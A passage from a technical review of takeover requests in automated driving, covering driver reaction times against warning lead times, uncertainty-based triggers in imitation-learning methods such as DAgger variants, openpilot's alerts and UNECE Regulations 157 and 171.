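| Speed | Warning used up by braking | Left for reacting, 3 s alarm | Left for reacting, 7 s alarm |
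|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 0.6 s | 2.4 s | 6.4 s |
| 30 mph | 1.1 s | 1.9 s | 5.9 s |
| 70 mph | 2.6 s | 0.4 s | 4.4 s |

A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to react would not stop in time with three seconds' warning at any of these speeds. An attentive test driver who reacts in 1.14 seconds would stop in time at 15 and 30 mph but not at 70. In the city, three seconds' warning therefore mainly helps drivers who were already watching the road.

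Average takeover times don't show how many drivers would respond too late, so the next table gives the estimated share who would react within the limits. The estimates use means and standard deviations from individual studies in the review. They assume that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail like that of observed takeover times.

| Driver's situation | Mean (standard deviation) | 15 mph, 3 s alarm | 30 mph, 3 s alarm | 70 mph, 3 s alarm | 70 mph, 7 s alarm |
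|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other task, light traffic | 2.58 s (0.97) | 51% | 25% | under 1% | 95% |
| Watching a video, light traffic | 2.23 s (1.27) | 67% | 48% | under 1% | 94% |
| Phone call, heavy traffic | 3.66 s (1.24) | 14% | 3% | under 1% | 76% |
| Reading, little time pressure | 3.61 s (1.79) | 27% | 12% | under 1% | 74% |

The video watchers do better than people with no task because the rows come from different experiments with different participants and hazards. The rows are better read as a range than as a ranking. The three-second columns are also somewhat pessimistic, since people hurry when time is short. But drivers who had only three seconds, travelling at 60 km/h, still took 2.07 seconds on average. To stop before a stationary object when braking at 6 m/s², they would have needed to react within 1.6 seconds. Reacting at 2.07 seconds, they would have hit it at about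 34 km/h.

The consistency monitor gave an average of 1.3 to 1.6 seconds of warning on current planners, which would leave a driver at 30 mph less than half a second to react.

Steering can change the answer at high speed. The warning used up by braking grows with speed, but the time needed to move sideways does not. If a car accelerates sideways at $a_y$ for half the manoeuvre and straightens out over the other half, moving across by $w$ metres takes

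$$t = 2\sqrt{\frac{w}{a_y}}$$

Steering 2 metres sideways, about a car's width, takes 1.4 seconds at a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s². Braking takes up less of the warning time than steering does below roughly 38 mph, and more at higher speeds. At 70 mph, a driver would have 1.6 seconds to react if they steered round the obstacle, compared with 0.4 seconds if they braked.

That is still too short for most distracted drivers. Steering needs the least time of any manoeuvre, but it also needs the most awareness, because the driver has to know that there is free space beside the car. Someone who has just looked up from a video is poorly prepared to judge this.

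### The seconds after a takeover

The calculation optimistically assumes full braking from the first moment. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems on real roads, and had 6,206 left after excluding turns, lane changes and planned stops. These drivers were supposed to be supervising and mostly took over on their own judgement. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off.

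The danger often kept growing after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead at the switch-off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

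The median time until such a conflict ended or returned to its earlier level was 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter of conflicts lasted more than 5 seconds. These durations roughly measure recovery time, which the lead time must also cover. Most of these conflicts were not emergencies, and the vehicle ahead was often moving, so the figures do not apply directly to a stationary obstacle.

Drivers also braked more gently than the calculation assumes. In the cases that the researchers classed as rapid closing, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% of the peaks exceeded 5 m/s². Some of those drivers may not have needed to brake harder, but at 3.3 m/s² a three-second alarm leaves 1.0 second to react at 30 mph. At 70 mph it leaves no time to react, because braking alone takes 4.7 seconds of warning.

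### Failures without an alarm

If the policy is wrong but its uncertainty is low, the car issues no takeover request, which researchers call a silent failure. In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues staged six silent failures for each of 48 drivers in a simulator. The car failed to react to hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and it gave no warning.

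Drivers did not intervene in 14.5% of the analysed events. When they did, they took over an average of 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. By the braking formula, that is about enough to stop from 30 mph at 6 m/s². The simulator paused as soon as the driver steered or braked and counted the takeover as a success, so some of the other 85.5% must be events that would have ended in a crash despite the takeover.

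The average driver would probably do worse than these participants, who were 23 to 42 years old, had practised a silent failure beforehand and had no video or phone to distract them. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for at least eight seconds. Even so, darkness cut the remaining time by 0.6 seconds, and hazards that started out hidden left about a second less than visible ones. In earlier experiments that Wang, He and colleagues summarise, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed further from their lane when lane keeping failed silently. Another experiment found that drivers braked later in silent failures than when they had been driving manually.

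The road data may also contain examples. In about 30% of their rapid-closing cases, Wang and Zhou could see a vehicle ahead in the video that was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or was recorded inconsistently. The recordings don't show why, so some of these discrepancies may come from the logging rather than the driving system.

Showing drivers what the car detects might help them catch such errors. Wang, He and colleagues projected boxes around detected objects onto some participants' view of the road, so that a missing box could reveal a missed pedestrian. The boxes raised these drivers' ratings of their own awareness. Other participants saw the car's planned path, which raised their trust in the car, and showing both raised trust most, even though the car failed at every staged hazard. The displays had no clear overall effect on whether drivers took over,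 but drivers who rated their awareness higher were more likely to take over.

### After false and missed alarms

A driver who has had many false alarms has reason to respond slowly to the next one or ignore it, an effect often called "crying wolf". The threshold calculations for uncertainty monitors suggest that this effect could be severe, since even RiskMonitor detected only about half of the dangerous episodes at 30 false alarms an hour. A missed failure gives a driver reason to watch the road more and to stop treating silence as a sign of safety.

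Takeover studies offer little direct evidence of how repeated false alarms affect drivers' responses. *DeepTake* (2020) describes simulator trials that mixed true alarms, false alarms and hazards with no alarm, but they were designed to train a program to predict how drivers take over. They do not show how a driver's response changes after the tenth false alarm, or after a week of them. In many other experiments, every request is genuine and comes within an hour of the participant's first encounter with the system, so participants have little reason to doubt it.

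Liang, Calvert and van Lint cite a warning that drivers may take an early takeover request for a mistake and decide not to respond. This is a problem for uncertainty monitors, because the obvious way to lengthen short lead times is to lower the alarm threshold. That would produce more false alarms, and it would also make some true ones seem false, because the driver would see an apparently clear road.

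*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, reports that drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. As a policy improves and goes longer without failing, its users will have better reasons to trust it and will probably be less prepared for its remaining failures.

### Showing uncertainty continuously

A car could display its uncertainty all the time, rather than only in a single alarm, so that the driver looks up before a takeover becomes urgent. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 34 people in a simulated car at 70 mph. All searched for shapes on a tablet while fog came and went. Half also had a display of a beating heart, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as visibility fell. After 20 minutes, the car requested a takeover seven seconds before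 it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

| Measure | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Lowest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

The difference in reaction time could be due to chance, but the takeovers were clearly safer and smoother with the display. A study that recorded only takeover time would have missed this benefit. Drivers with the display probably did better because they were better informed before the request came. In the last 40 seconds, when the fog was thick, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by about 22 percentage points. Drivers without the display could see the same fog through the windscreen but did not significantly change where they looked.

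Trust followed the same pattern, falling as the fog thickened among drivers with the display but not varying with visibility in the other group. This may explain why earlier studies disagree about whether uncertainty displays raise or lower trust, though what matters for safety is whether trust falls at the right moments. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, note, for example, that a display of cartoon faces raised trust and a display of seven bars lowered it.

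The heartbeat display also had drawbacks that few people would accept on every journey. Before the takeover, it attracted 12% of the drivers' gaze, which could have gone to the road. Drivers with the display solved fewer puzzles even in clear weather, reported more effort and disliked having to keep checking it.

Gerber and colleagues found that a less demanding display may have no effect. They showed 215 people a 14-minute recorded drive while the participants watched short documentaries projected in front of the windscreen. One group had coloured bars beside the video that grew and reddened with uncertainty. For another group, the picture disappeared whenever uncertainty was high, and they saw a message to check the environment. A third group had both.

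| Group | Average time looking at the video area |
|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s |
| With bars | 512 s |
| With interruptions | 376 s |
| With both | 355 s |

With the bars, people spent slightly longer looking at the video, but the difference could be chance. Interruptions reduced viewing time by more than a minute and a half. This was partly because the video disappeared during interruptions, but these groups also looked at it less while it was playing. They seem to have picked up a habit of checking the road. The participants could not steer the recorded car, so the study doesn't show whether this habit would have improved a takeover.

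Displaying a confidence value can even delay a driver's response when the car's prediction is uncertain and a quick response is needed. *Can you rely on me* reports a simulator study in which the car's prediction of a pedestrian's behavior was uncertain, and the 49 participants could enter their own decision to stop or drive on. They took longer when the car showed a confidence value with its intended decision, and longest when the value was low. They also trusted the system less.

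A short warning before the takeover request may be a better compromise. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested such a warning in an online simulation with 60 people, who reported feeling better prepared and understanding the reason for the request more clearly. These ratings came from people at a computer, so they are weak evidence about driving.

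### The missing experiment

None of these displays used the uncertainty of a driving policy. Kunze and colleagues' heartbeat display followed a fixed formula based on visibility, and Gerber and colleagues took their uncertainty values from 18 experts who watched the drive and rated it with a mouse wheel. In the studies of policy uncertainty, a program or an automatic brake took the human's place. No published experiment appears to have tested how ordinary drivers respond to takeover requests triggered by the uncertainty of the end-to-end policy that is driving.

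Some work comes close to testing whether drivers can respond in time. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* gave as a reason for its research that no one had shown uncertainty could work in a car with shared control, but it went no further than proposing a formula. Other researchers have shown online audiences a real prototype's predictions on recorded video, but those viewers could not take the wheel. Fridman and colleagues' alarm, which compares two steering systems, used a real car's behaviour, but the result that Kuhn quotes concerns predicting disengagements, not how drivers respond to the alarm.

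Takeover time and lead time are probably related, so subtracting the average of one from the average of the other isn't a reliable way to estimate whether drivers can respond in time. Heavy traffic adds almost a second to takeover time, and it also creates sudden dangers that give a monitor little warning. Fog can make a policy uncertain while hiding the hazard from the driver. The slowest responses may therefore coincide with the shortest warnings, in which case the averages would make handovers look safer than they are.

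The scripted signals were also better than any real one. The heartbeat never rose without fog, whereas Michelmore and colleagues' mutual information was above the threshold in 28% of normal moments. A driver watching the mutual information might learn to ignore it. The takeover request in the heartbeat study was also unrealistically early. It came seven seconds before impact, which is about 219 metres at 70 mph, but visibility was only about 91 metres. A camera could have detected the stopped vehicle only about 2.9 seconds before impact, so a policy's uncertainty about the vehicle could not have triggered the request that early.

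Scripted takeovers usually begin with the car driving steadily in its lane. When a policy fails, the car may already be drifting or turning the wrong way as the driver grabs the wheel, so the driver must first undo the policy's last command. How much longer this takes is unknown.

A simulator study could test all this without endangering anyone. A current planner would drive participants who were busy with a phone or a film, over enough hours for false alarms to affect their behaviour. One group would get takeover requests triggered by the planner's uncertainty, another would get equally frequent requests at random times, and a third would have a car that braked by itself. Comparing crashes across the groups would show whether the uncertainty signal helps and whether handing over to a person prevents more crashes than automatic braking. Feng calls for a related comparison between cars that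 plan their driving and their communication with the driver together and cars that plan the two separately.

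## Using takeovers to train the policy

Takeovers also produce training data. When an expert steers the car out of trouble, the recording shows how to recover from a situation that the policy caused. Recordings of good driving rarely contain such situations. Several training methods use the policy's uncertainty to decide when the expert should step in, so their experiments also test signals that could trigger a takeover on the road.

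### Why good driving is not enough

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, work out how badly small errors can compound. Suppose a policy chooses wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert visits. Over a drive of $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can reach

$$T^2\epsilon$$

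A policy that makes $T$ decisions during a drive has $T$ chances to make a first mistake. That mistake may take the car somewhere the expert never went, and the policy may then get every remaining decision wrong. With ten decisions a second and an error rate of 0.01%, a 100-second drive could have 100 mistakes, and a 200-second drive could have 400. These counts are a worst case, which some problems do reach.

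Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and record what the expert would do in each situation it reaches.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and retrain.
4. Repeat, and keep the version that performs best on separate test drives.

The policy now learns from the situations it creates. If $\epsilon$ is its error rate in those situations, the bound on the extra cost becomes roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. An expert who gets the car back on course within a few steps keeps $u$ small. If the expert can't recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

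In the racing game Super Tux Kart, DAgger failed fewer laps than plain behaviour cloning, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). But DAgger needs to know what the expert would do at every step, and in one common version a weighted coin toss decides each time whether the expert or the policy controls the car. An expert that is a program can work this way, but a person whose steering only sometimes moves the car gets confusing feedback and may start to overcorrect. Later methods therefore replace the coin toss with a rule for when the expert should drive.

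### Predicting disagreement

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict when the policy's steering would differ from the expert's. Their method, SafeDAgger, hands control to the expert when the predicted squared difference exceeds 0.0025, which is a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. The second network uses the features the policy computes from the camera image, so it doesn't need to know the expert's steering. It is the same general kind of trained monitor as Hecker and colleagues' failure predictor.

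Zhang and Cho used the racing simulator TORCS, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a program that had access to the exact state of the road and traffic. After ordinary imitation learning, the policy drove perfectly when the second network could hand control to the expert, which drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of retraining on the flagged situations, the policy drove perfectly on its own. DAgger improved more slowly when given the same number of new examples, chosen at random.

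These shares don't measure how often control switched, and a network that makes a new decision at every step could cause many very short takeovers. A version that predicted disagreement one second ahead gave similar results, but one second is still far too little time for most people to take over.

### Spread as the trigger

A research group at Stanford then tried two triggers based on spread. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, run the policy $N$ times with dropout and compute the share of outputs $a_j$ that fall within a distance $\tau$ of the expert's action:

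$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|a_j - a_{\text{expert}}| \le \tau\,\big]$$

The policy drives only if a large enough share of its passes give a steering angle within $\tau$ of the expert's. Suppose the expert steers 3 degrees, $\tau$ is 2 degrees and the required share is 60%. If the passes give 2, 3, 3 and 4 degrees, all of them qualify and the policy keeps control. Only half qualify if they give −6, 1, 5 and 12 degrees, so the expert takes over even though the average is 3 degrees.

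With this rule, a simulated car that had to leave a room using noisy distance measurements stayed safe throughout, and its policy learned better than with the other methods tested. But the rule cannot serve as a takeover alarm on the road, because it needs the expert's action at every moment, and a car that already had the right action could take it without alerting a human.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the policy drive only if it meets two separate conditions. The average output of its ensemble must be close to the expert's action, and the variance of the ensemble, called doubt, must be low. Doubt can be checked without an expert. The reason for limiting it is that good drivers keep away from danger, so a situation unlike anything in their recordings is probably closer to danger.

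The paper compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, with each set to permit the same number of situations. The low-doubt condition permitted situations close to the training data, while the agreement condition also let the policy act in dangerous places where its action matched the expert's by chance. Doubt alone also did better than agreement alone on a simulated running robot. Neither task involved driving, and the paper gives no method for choosing the thresholds. It acknowledges that familiar situations can be dangerous when the expert has to pass close to a hazard, as a driver does in a narrow gap between parked cars.

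### Handing over to people in CARLA

Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, tested an uncertainty trigger with human drivers. Their method, UAIL, makes 20 dropout passes for each camera image and combines four measures of their spread:

$$U = \big[\,TD \cdot H \cdot VR + \lambda\,SD\,\big]^2$$

$H$ is the entropy of the outputs and $VR$ is the variation ratio. $TD$ measures how much the outputs have changed since the previous image, $SD$ is their average distance from the most common output, and $\lambda$ puts the terms on a similar scale. UAIL adds up recent scores and gives control to the human when the sum passes a threshold.

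Twelve people drove with a steering wheel in CARLA's Town 1, for two hours in total under each of three conditions. In the first, the policy had control 40% of the time, at random. In the second, the program added random disturbances to the human's driving. In the third, it switched control between the human and the policy based on the policy's uncertainty. Cui and colleagues also tried adding existing recordings to the training data instead of the new drives. The table shows how often the retrained policies completed a set of junction tests.

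| Data added to the starting set | Infraction rate during collection | Success, Town 1 | Success, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41% | 24% |
| Old recordings, chosen at random | – | 52% | 34% |
| Old recordings with the highest uncertainty | – | 68% | 51% |
| New drives, random switching | 20.05% | 58% | 44% |
| New drives, random disturbances | 19.54% | 73% | 51% |
| New drives, switching by uncertainty | 13.83% | 74% | 61% |

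Switching by uncertainty made data collection safer than either alternative and clearly beat random switching. Its advantage over random disturbances appears only in Town 2, and the paper gives no error margins.

These people received control because the driving policy was uncertain, which is rare in this field. But the program recorded their steering at every frame, even while the policy was driving, so they had to steer throughout. The study therefore doesn't show how quickly a distracted driver would respond.

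Cui and colleagues also measured how well the score predicted infractions within about 1, 1.7 or 3.3 seconds. It did better than the raw spread of the steering or throttle, but an alarm one frame before the infraction counted as a success. A single threshold would also be hard to set, because it would be triggered more by turning than by unfamiliar surroundings. Median uncertainty was only about 4% higher in Town 2 than in Town 1, and 3% higher in unfamiliar weather. In the most familiar conditions, it was 0.87 when the car was told to turn right and 0.67 when it was told to go straight.

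### Learning a threshold from human interventions

With HG-DAgger, the policy drives until the human judges the situation unsafe. The human then takes over, drives back to safety, and returns control with a button. Only the human's driving during these takeovers goes into the training data. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, expected this to give better examples than DAgger, because the human has full control for as long as it takes to recover.

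The policy is an ensemble that outputs a steering angle and a speed. Its doubt combines the variances of the two:

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\text{steering})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\text{speed})^2}$$

The program logs the policy's uncertainty each time the human takes over. After training, it sets the risk threshold to the average of the last quarter of the logged values, because they come from versions of the policy closest to the final one.

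The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The policy received the car's position, heading, speed, and distances to the lane edges and obstacles, so it was simpler than one that drives from camera images. Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold in simulation by starting the car in situations above and below it.

| Doubt at the start | Collisions | Road departures | Average time off the road |
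|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | One per 1,650 m | One per 1,650 m | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | One per 133 m | One per 83 m | 3.7 s |

The threshold clearly separated safer starts from riskier ones. However, starting positions ranged up to 6 metres from the median and each lane was 3 metres wide, so some of the risky starts may already have been off the road, where a much cruder warning would also have worked.

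Kelly and colleagues also tested the methods on a real car, an MG with lidar, using simulated obstacles and a safety driver. A second person, who could see the obstacles, took over with an extra steering wheel. Over roughly a kilometre of driving with each method, behaviour cloning had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving to be conclusive.

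They also mapped the real-car policy's doubt across the road for 40 random arrangements of obstacles. The learned threshold was close to the best possible for distinguishing free space from areas that were off the road or occupied by a car. Raising it by a fairly small factor marked dangerous areas as safe, and lowering it marked safe areas as dangerous.

This is encouraging, but the threshold would probably be too high for a road alarm. It is an average, so many of the interventions happened while doubt was below it. If the logged values were 1, 2, 3 and 10, the threshold would be 4, and in three of the four cases the human would have acted before the alarm. A useful alarm would have to sound several seconds before the human saw the danger, and the log contains no values from then. The log also leaves out ordinary driving, so we can't use it to estimate how often the alarm would sound without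 cause. Kelly and colleagues describe using the threshold to switch controllers as future work, and they warn that HG-DAgger itself is unsuitable where a human can't react quickly.

### Predicted collisions and recoverability

Recent work on larger planners relies more on predicted danger to trigger takeovers. In *TakeAD*, a rule-based expert called PDM-Lite runs in the background and gets the exact positions of all road users from the simulator. It takes over when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2. After several rounds of training on these takeovers, the policy's Bench2Drive driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, rose from 61.82 to 71.39. Its success rate rose from 25.35% to 40.83%, with little further gain after the fourth round.

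Imitating the expert accounted for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison, DAgger-style training alone raised the score to 63.64. Adding a step that makes the expert's action more probable than the policy's own choice raised it to 65.85.

One weakness of this approach is that the training data begin only once the car is in trouble. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the second before each takeover. Nobody has demonstrated the right action at that point, so the paper's method, TakeVLA, trains the model to write a warning that suits the coming danger. The expert takes over if the policy ignores the expert's braking for half a second, if a collision is less than a second away at current speeds, or if the car is stuck. TakeVLA scored 89.72 on Bench2Drive, 4.93 more than SimLingo, the model it started from, and average time to collision rose by 11.76%.

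*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) takes DAgger's condition that the expert must be able to recover and uses it to decide when the expert takes over. The takeover must come late enough for the policy to reach the dangerous situations it needs to learn from, but early enough for the expert to demonstrate a way out. In the paper's tests, the expert could find a collision-free plan in 95.4% of cases 1.6 to 2 seconds before a crash, but in only 58.0% during the last 0.4 seconds.

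When PDM-Lite predicts a collision, RoG-DAgger first simulates full braking. If braking wouldn't prevent the collision, it tries paths shifted sideways by up to 3 metres and, at junctions, several lower speeds.

| Predicted collision despite full braking | Search for another plan | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not needed | The policy keeps driving |
| In 1 to 1.5 s | Succeeds in two of four consecutive frames | The expert takes over |
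| In under 1 s | Succeeds | The expert takes over |
| In under 1 s | Fails | Emergency braking |

RoG-DAgger raised SimLingo's Bench2Drive score from 85.07 to 90.11 and its success rate from 67.27% to 73.29%. On Longest6 v2, which has much longer routes, the score rose from 22 to 45. On unfamiliar scenarios in another benchmark, the success rate rose from 55% to 63%. The trigger contributed to these gains, since leaving out the data it collected lowered the Bench2Drive success rate by 6.2 percentage points, even with the same amount of training data.

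They also compared four triggers on the same recorded drives, of which 276 ended in a collision and 699 did not. The table is based on each trigger's first activation in a drive, and the last column covers only activations in the final two seconds.

| Trigger | In the last 2 s before the crash | Earlier | Never | Drives without a crash | Median time before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering differs from the expert's | 39 | 235 | 2 | 618 | 1.62 s |
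| Policy fails to brake with the expert | 14 | 259 | 3 | 660 | 1.45 s |
| Collision predicted at current speeds | 138 | 133 | 5 | 416 | 0.95 s |
| Braking no longer enough | 180 | 40 | 56 | 204 | 0.72 s |

The recoverability trigger was by far the most selective, with a precision of 82%, but this scoring counts any activation more than two seconds before a crash as a mistake. If those early activations were responses to the coming danger, they are the ones a human driver would need. The comparison also excludes 58 drives in which either the expert's model did not include the obstacle or the other road user was out of view.

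None of the four triggers uses uncertainty, and *TakeAD* also does not compare them with one that does. Zhong and colleagues argue that ensemble disagreement may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, but they do not test this. The move away from uncertainty therefore does not show that uncertainty is a worse trigger for collecting driving data.

### Why a training trigger can fail on the road

Needless takeovers do little harm in a simulator. Zhong and colleagues also trained a policy with TakeVLA's triggers, including the braking rule that activated in 660 of the 699 crash-free drives. They collected about three times as much data as with RoG-DAgger, and the driving score still rose from 85.98 to 87.61. On the road, a person who had to take over on nearly every safe trip would soon switch the system off.

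Late takeovers also do little harm in a simulator, whereas on the road each of the 56 missed crashes would be real. In training, late takeovers can even be useful. RoG-DAgger includes a separate run in which the expert takes over only after a collision or another infraction. That run supplied about half of the new training data and covers kinds of failure that the recoverability trigger misses.

The recoverability trigger also depends on an expert who can act at once. When Zhong and colleagues delayed the takeover by 0.3 seconds, the car hit the road user that had set off the trigger in 28.0% of cases, up from 11.1%. Even attentive test drivers take about 1.1 seconds. Because the trigger fires only once braking is no longer enough, it leaves a human too little time to take over. It also requires exact position data that no real car has.

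Training the policy on takeovers also changes the uncertainty signal that triggers them. As the policy learns from situations in which it was uncertain, its epistemic uncertainty in those situations should fall, so engineers would have to reset the alarm threshold after each round of training.

Uncertainty may be more useful for choosing what to learn from after a drive than for triggering a takeover during it. In Cui and colleagues' tests, adding only the most uncertain old recordings gave a better policy than adding all of them. Success rates in the two towns were 68% and 51% with the selected recordings, compared with 55% and 40% with all of them. This use requires only a rough ranking of recordings, and nobody has to respond in time.

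## What production driving systems use to request a takeover

Production driving systems may request a takeover when a component fails, when the car is about to leave the roads or weather it was designed for, or when the driver stops paying attention. Requests triggered by the driving policy's uncertainty are much harder to find, and most manufacturers don't publish enough to show whether they use them.

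### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system that uses an end-to-end network. According to the owner's manual, drivers must take over immediately when the screen shows a red steering wheel and a takeover message. The manual also lists bad weather, glare and dirty cameras as conditions that can impair the system. A cabin camera monitors whether the driver is watching the road. Tesla does not disclose what in the software triggers the takeover message, so outsiders can't tell whether the network's uncertainty plays any part.

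Wayve, a British company, supplies an end-to-end policy to carmakers. Nissan has announced that cars using it will launch in its 2027 fiscal year. Wayve has also not disclosed what triggers a takeover request.

### What openpilot's network predicts

More is known about openpilot, a Level 2 system from the American company comma.ai, because its code is public. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026) describes two networks. One extracts features from two camera views, and the other uses the last two seconds of those features to determine how sharply to turn and how much to accelerate. *openpilot 0.11* reports that the company trained the current version entirely in a simulator learned from driving video.

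The network outputs five possible paths and an estimate of its own error. Training fits both with a loss based on the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve. For a human position $y$, a predicted position $\mu$ and a predicted error $b$, the loss is

$$\ell = \frac{|y-\mu|}{b} + \ln(2b)$$

If the predictions for some kind of scene are off by 0.2 metres on average, the loss is lowest when $b$ is 0.2, so the network learns how large its errors usually are in scenes like those in its training data. Estimating $b$ takes a single pass through the network. But nothing in the loss makes $b$ large for a scene unlike any in training, so $b$ does not measure epistemic uncertainty.

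Openpilot also predicts what the driver will do. Its public code defines outputs for the probability that the driver will brake, accelerate or override the steering within two, four, six, eight and ten seconds. The comma four, the company's latest device, turns some of these into a coloured "confidence ball" on its screen. The display code takes the highest predicted probability of a braking disengagement and the highest for a steering override, and computes

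$$\text{confidence} = (1-p_{\text{brake}})(1-p_{\text{steer}})$$

If the two probabilities are 10% and 20%, confidence is 0.72. The ball drops as confidence falls, but a low position alone does not trigger a takeover request.

This signal resembles the research monitors trained on disengagements more than it resembles dropout or an ensemble, because it comes from what drivers did and not from disagreement between networks. If drivers regularly fail to notice a hazard, the recordings contain few interventions before it, so the predicted probability stays low. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction would give the probability of an intervention, which is usually much higher than that of a crash.

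### Openpilot's takeover requests

One of openpilot's takeover requests does depend on the network's uncertainty. Besides planning a path, the network estimates the car's speed from the camera images, with a standard deviation. If that standard deviation becomes very large while the car is moving, the code treats this as a sign that the network is processing the scene poorly. Openpilot then tells the driver to take control immediately, and switches itself off after three seconds unless the problem clears.

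This alert applies the proposal in a product, but only narrowly, because a network could estimate the car's speed accurately from the road surface and still steer towards an obstacle it had misread. No published figures appear to show how often the alert comes before a failure, or how early.

The same three-second countdown follows other problems, such as a temporary delay in the software or an unbuckled seat belt. Openpilot also alerts the driver when a bend needs more steering than it can apply, and it can sound a collision warning when the network predicts hard braking. A separate network monitors the driver through a camera, and *openpilot Documentation* lists alerts for distracted and sleeping drivers.

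Openpilot relies on a separate microcontroller for its basic safety, not on any of these predictions. Commands to the car pass through the microcontroller, which blocks them when the driver brakes or presses cancel, or when the main computer stops responding. It also limits steering so that moving the car one metre sideways takes about 0.9 seconds. Test drivers took 1.14 seconds on average to take over. At constant sideways acceleration, the car would move about 1.6 metres in that time, which could put it partly in the next lane.

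*comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* sums up the design philosophy as "Doing nothing is always a safe option" in a Level 2 system. This holds only if the driver is ready to steer. If the system stops steering halfway round a bend and the driver doesn't take over, the car leaves its lane.

### Ten seconds under Regulation 157

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems at speeds up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and physically separate oncoming traffic. These are Level 3 systems, so the driver may look away from the road. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand".

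The regulation sets the timing of a takeover request according to its cause. For an event known in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the car must issue the request when it detects the event. The car must also issue a request immediately if a failure stops the system from meeting the regulation.

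If the driver doesn't respond, the request must become more insistent within four seconds and include a vibration or another warning the driver can feel. The car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It then switches on its hazard lights and stops, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². If it can change lanes safely, it may stop on the hard shoulder instead of in its lane.

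The ten seconds are the shortest time the car must normally wait before starting to stop by itself. They don't guarantee ten seconds of warning before a hazard, because a sudden obstacle can appear much closer. For planned events, they do imply a long warning. The table assumes that the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Travelled in ten seconds | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
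|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m | 14 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 525 m | 19 s |

These warnings are far longer than any that uncertainty monitors have given before a crash. The regulation also requires the system to keep driving while it waits for the human. That works when the car is approaching a motorway exit, because the policy can still drive. But when the policy's uncertainty triggers the request, the policy may not be able to drive safely for another ten seconds. The regulation allows an immediate minimum risk manoeuvre after a severe failure, but its example is the failure of an essential component such as a control unit. A working network in an unfamiliar scene does not clearly fit that definition.

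The regulation requires the car, rather than the driver, to perform an emergency manoeuvre when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision. With a stationary obstacle, that point comes 1.7 seconds before impact at 60 km/h and 3.6 seconds before impact at 130 km/h. At that higher speed, an uncertainty alarm three seconds before impact would therefore sound when the car should already be braking hard.

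UNECE also requires the car to check that the driver can respond. The car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, each within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it must warn the driver and issue a takeover request after at most 15 seconds of warning. When any request begins, films and other entertainment on the car's own screens must stop, but a phone in the driver's hand can keep playing.

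### Supervised systems under Regulation 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, in which the driver remains responsible throughout. The car must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time" when it detects it is approaching a system limit, and immediately when it detects it has passed one. The regulation sets no minimum for that lead time. The system's actions must also stay controllable, given the driver's likely reaction time.

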